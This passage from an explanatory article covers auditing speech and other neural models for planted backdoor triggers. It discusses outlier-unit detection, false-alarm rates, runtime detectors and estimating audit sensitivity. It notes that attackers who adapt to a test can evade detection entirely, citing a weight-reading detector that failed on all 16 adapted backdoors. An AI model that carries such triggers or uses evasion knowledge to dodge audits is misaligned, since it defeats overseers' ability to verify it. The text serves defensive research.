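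*SpeechGuard* (2026) describes a gap in defences for speech recognition, and Wang and colleagues say that defences for audio are still at an early stage.

### Looking for unusual units

When an auditor has no particular behaviour in mind, synthesised inputs can help to pick out units that differ from the rest of their layer. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, synthesised several images for each unit of an image network and measured how strongly they activated every unit in the same layer. This gives each unit i a list of average activations, r_i. The distance between units i and j is

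d = √( (1 − cos(r_i, r_j)) / 2 )

The distance is 0 if the two lists are proportional and about 0.71 if they are unrelated. A standard outlier detector then flags the most isolated units.

In MobileNetV2, a widely used classifier, the program flagged 13 of 1,280 channels, four of which appeared to detect Chinese characters. The training pictures had no category for text, so these channels had probably learned from watermarks. In CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, the program flagged six of 2,048 channels. One detected white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to respond to rare but natural things.

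The researcher decides in advance what share of the units to flag, about 1% in MobileNetV2 and 0.25% in CLIP, so the program would flag roughly the same number in a faultless network. In a third network, Bykov and colleagues had to raise the share from 1% to 3.5% before the program flagged a unit that detects Latin letters. After they retrained that network on chest X-rays, the unit still distinguished pictures with text almost as well as before (AUC 0.81, down from 0.84). A fault in a public model can therefore persist in models that other people build from it.

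This is an advantage for sound because nobody has to listen until the program has picked out a few units. The comparison might work even with noisy clips, because Bykov and colleagues found that their synthesised images were far from natural pictures but gave similar distances between units. In a speech encoder, the method might flag a unit that detects the hum of one recording studio. But if thousands of hours of training data came from that studio, many units might respond to the hum and none would look unusual. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss faults that are widespread in a layer.

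### False alarms

Even an accurate search produces mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, two of which respond to planted triggers. A search flags 90% of the trigger features and 1% of the others:

2 × 0.9 + 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 1.8 + 100 ≈ 102

Fewer than two of the 102 flagged features, or about one in 57, are real. The same search on a model without triggers would flag 100, give or take ten, so the auditor can't tell from the number of flagged features whether the model has been tampered with.

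The later steps of the procedure remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that the test on new recordings and the test with the feature disabled each pass 90% of the real triggers and 5% of the others:

| Stage | Real triggers left | False alarms left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 2 | 9,998 | 0.02% |
| After the search | 1.8 | 100 | 1.8% |
| After the test on new recordings | 1.6 | 5 | 24% |
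| After disabling the feature | 1.5 | 0.25 | 85% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the tests' errors are independent. If the auditor tests a flagged feature by adding the synthesised clip itself to new recordings, a noise that caused a false positive in the search will probably cause one in this test too. The test should instead use newly recorded sounds that match the written hypothesis.

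False alarms are also a problem for detectors that check each sound as it arrives. Wang and colleagues' detector changes a recording in several ways and tests whether the model's label changes. It treats as suspicious any label that stays the same when other sounds drown out the speech, or that changes after a harmless alteration. Averaged over seven attacks, its equal error rate was 4.54%, meaning that at one setting it misses 4.54% of triggered recordings and flags the same share of ordinary ones. The detector needs no access to the model's weights, but it can catch a trigger only when someone uses that trigger.

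### Sounds that no test set contains

The best argument for synthesis is that it can point to things missing from the auditor's data. Bykov and colleagues describe a CLIP unit that responds to *Star Wars*. A synthesised image suggested this, but the ImageNet photographs that activated the unit most did not, because ImageNet has no pictures from the films. In an audio model, a unit might similarly respond to the theme tune of a programme that no public sound collection includes. The auditor could use a rough synthesised version to work out which recordings to look for.

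The search may instead find a noise that works only as an exact sequence of samples. To check for this, the auditor can play the noise through a loudspeaker, record it in an ordinary room and test the new recording. If the effect disappears, the model is unlikely to encounter the problem by accident. The finding may still matter if strangers can send audio files to the model, since attackers can use the same optimisation.

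Casper and colleagues (2023) developed a program that matches synthesised patches with real pictures. It searches a collection for natural patches that produce similar activations, pastes them into other photographs and keeps the ones that change the label. An auditor could do the same with short recordings mixed into other clips. The method was among the best on their benchmark, but in the 2024 competition it identified only one of the four secret triggers. It also depends on the collection, so it can't confirm a sound that nobody has recorded.

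### When the search finds nothing

How much a failed search shows depends on how often it would have found a trigger if there was one. Suppose that 10% of the models an auditor receives contain a trigger, and that the follow-up tests remove all false alarms. If the search finds 90% of triggers, a failed search lowers the probability of a trigger from 10% to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

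If the search finds only 16% of triggers, the probability is still 8.5%.

The lower figure comes from a competition on text models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the best teams recovered about 16% of the planted triggers, roughly what they could have achieved by randomly sampling similar sentences. They found other prompts that caused the same behaviour much more easily, and these accidental triggers were hard to tell from the planted ones. Finding an input that produces the behaviour is therefore not evidence enough that someone planted it.

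An attacker who expects an audit can also make the trigger harder to find. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test that reads part of a trigger phrase from a text model's weights. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors, which alone would have suggested a success rate of at least 80%, but on none of the 16 whose maker had adapted to the test. A speech audit that performs well on ordinary triggers could also fail when the attacker has adapted to it.

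The auditor can estimate the success rate by planting known triggers in copies of the model and asking a colleague who doesn't know them to run the whole procedure. The triggers should include added sounds, echoes and changes of pitch, and someone trying to evade the search should design some of them. If the colleague finds nine of ten tones but no echoes, a failed search on the original model is fairly good evidence that it has no planted tone, but doesn't help rule out an echo.
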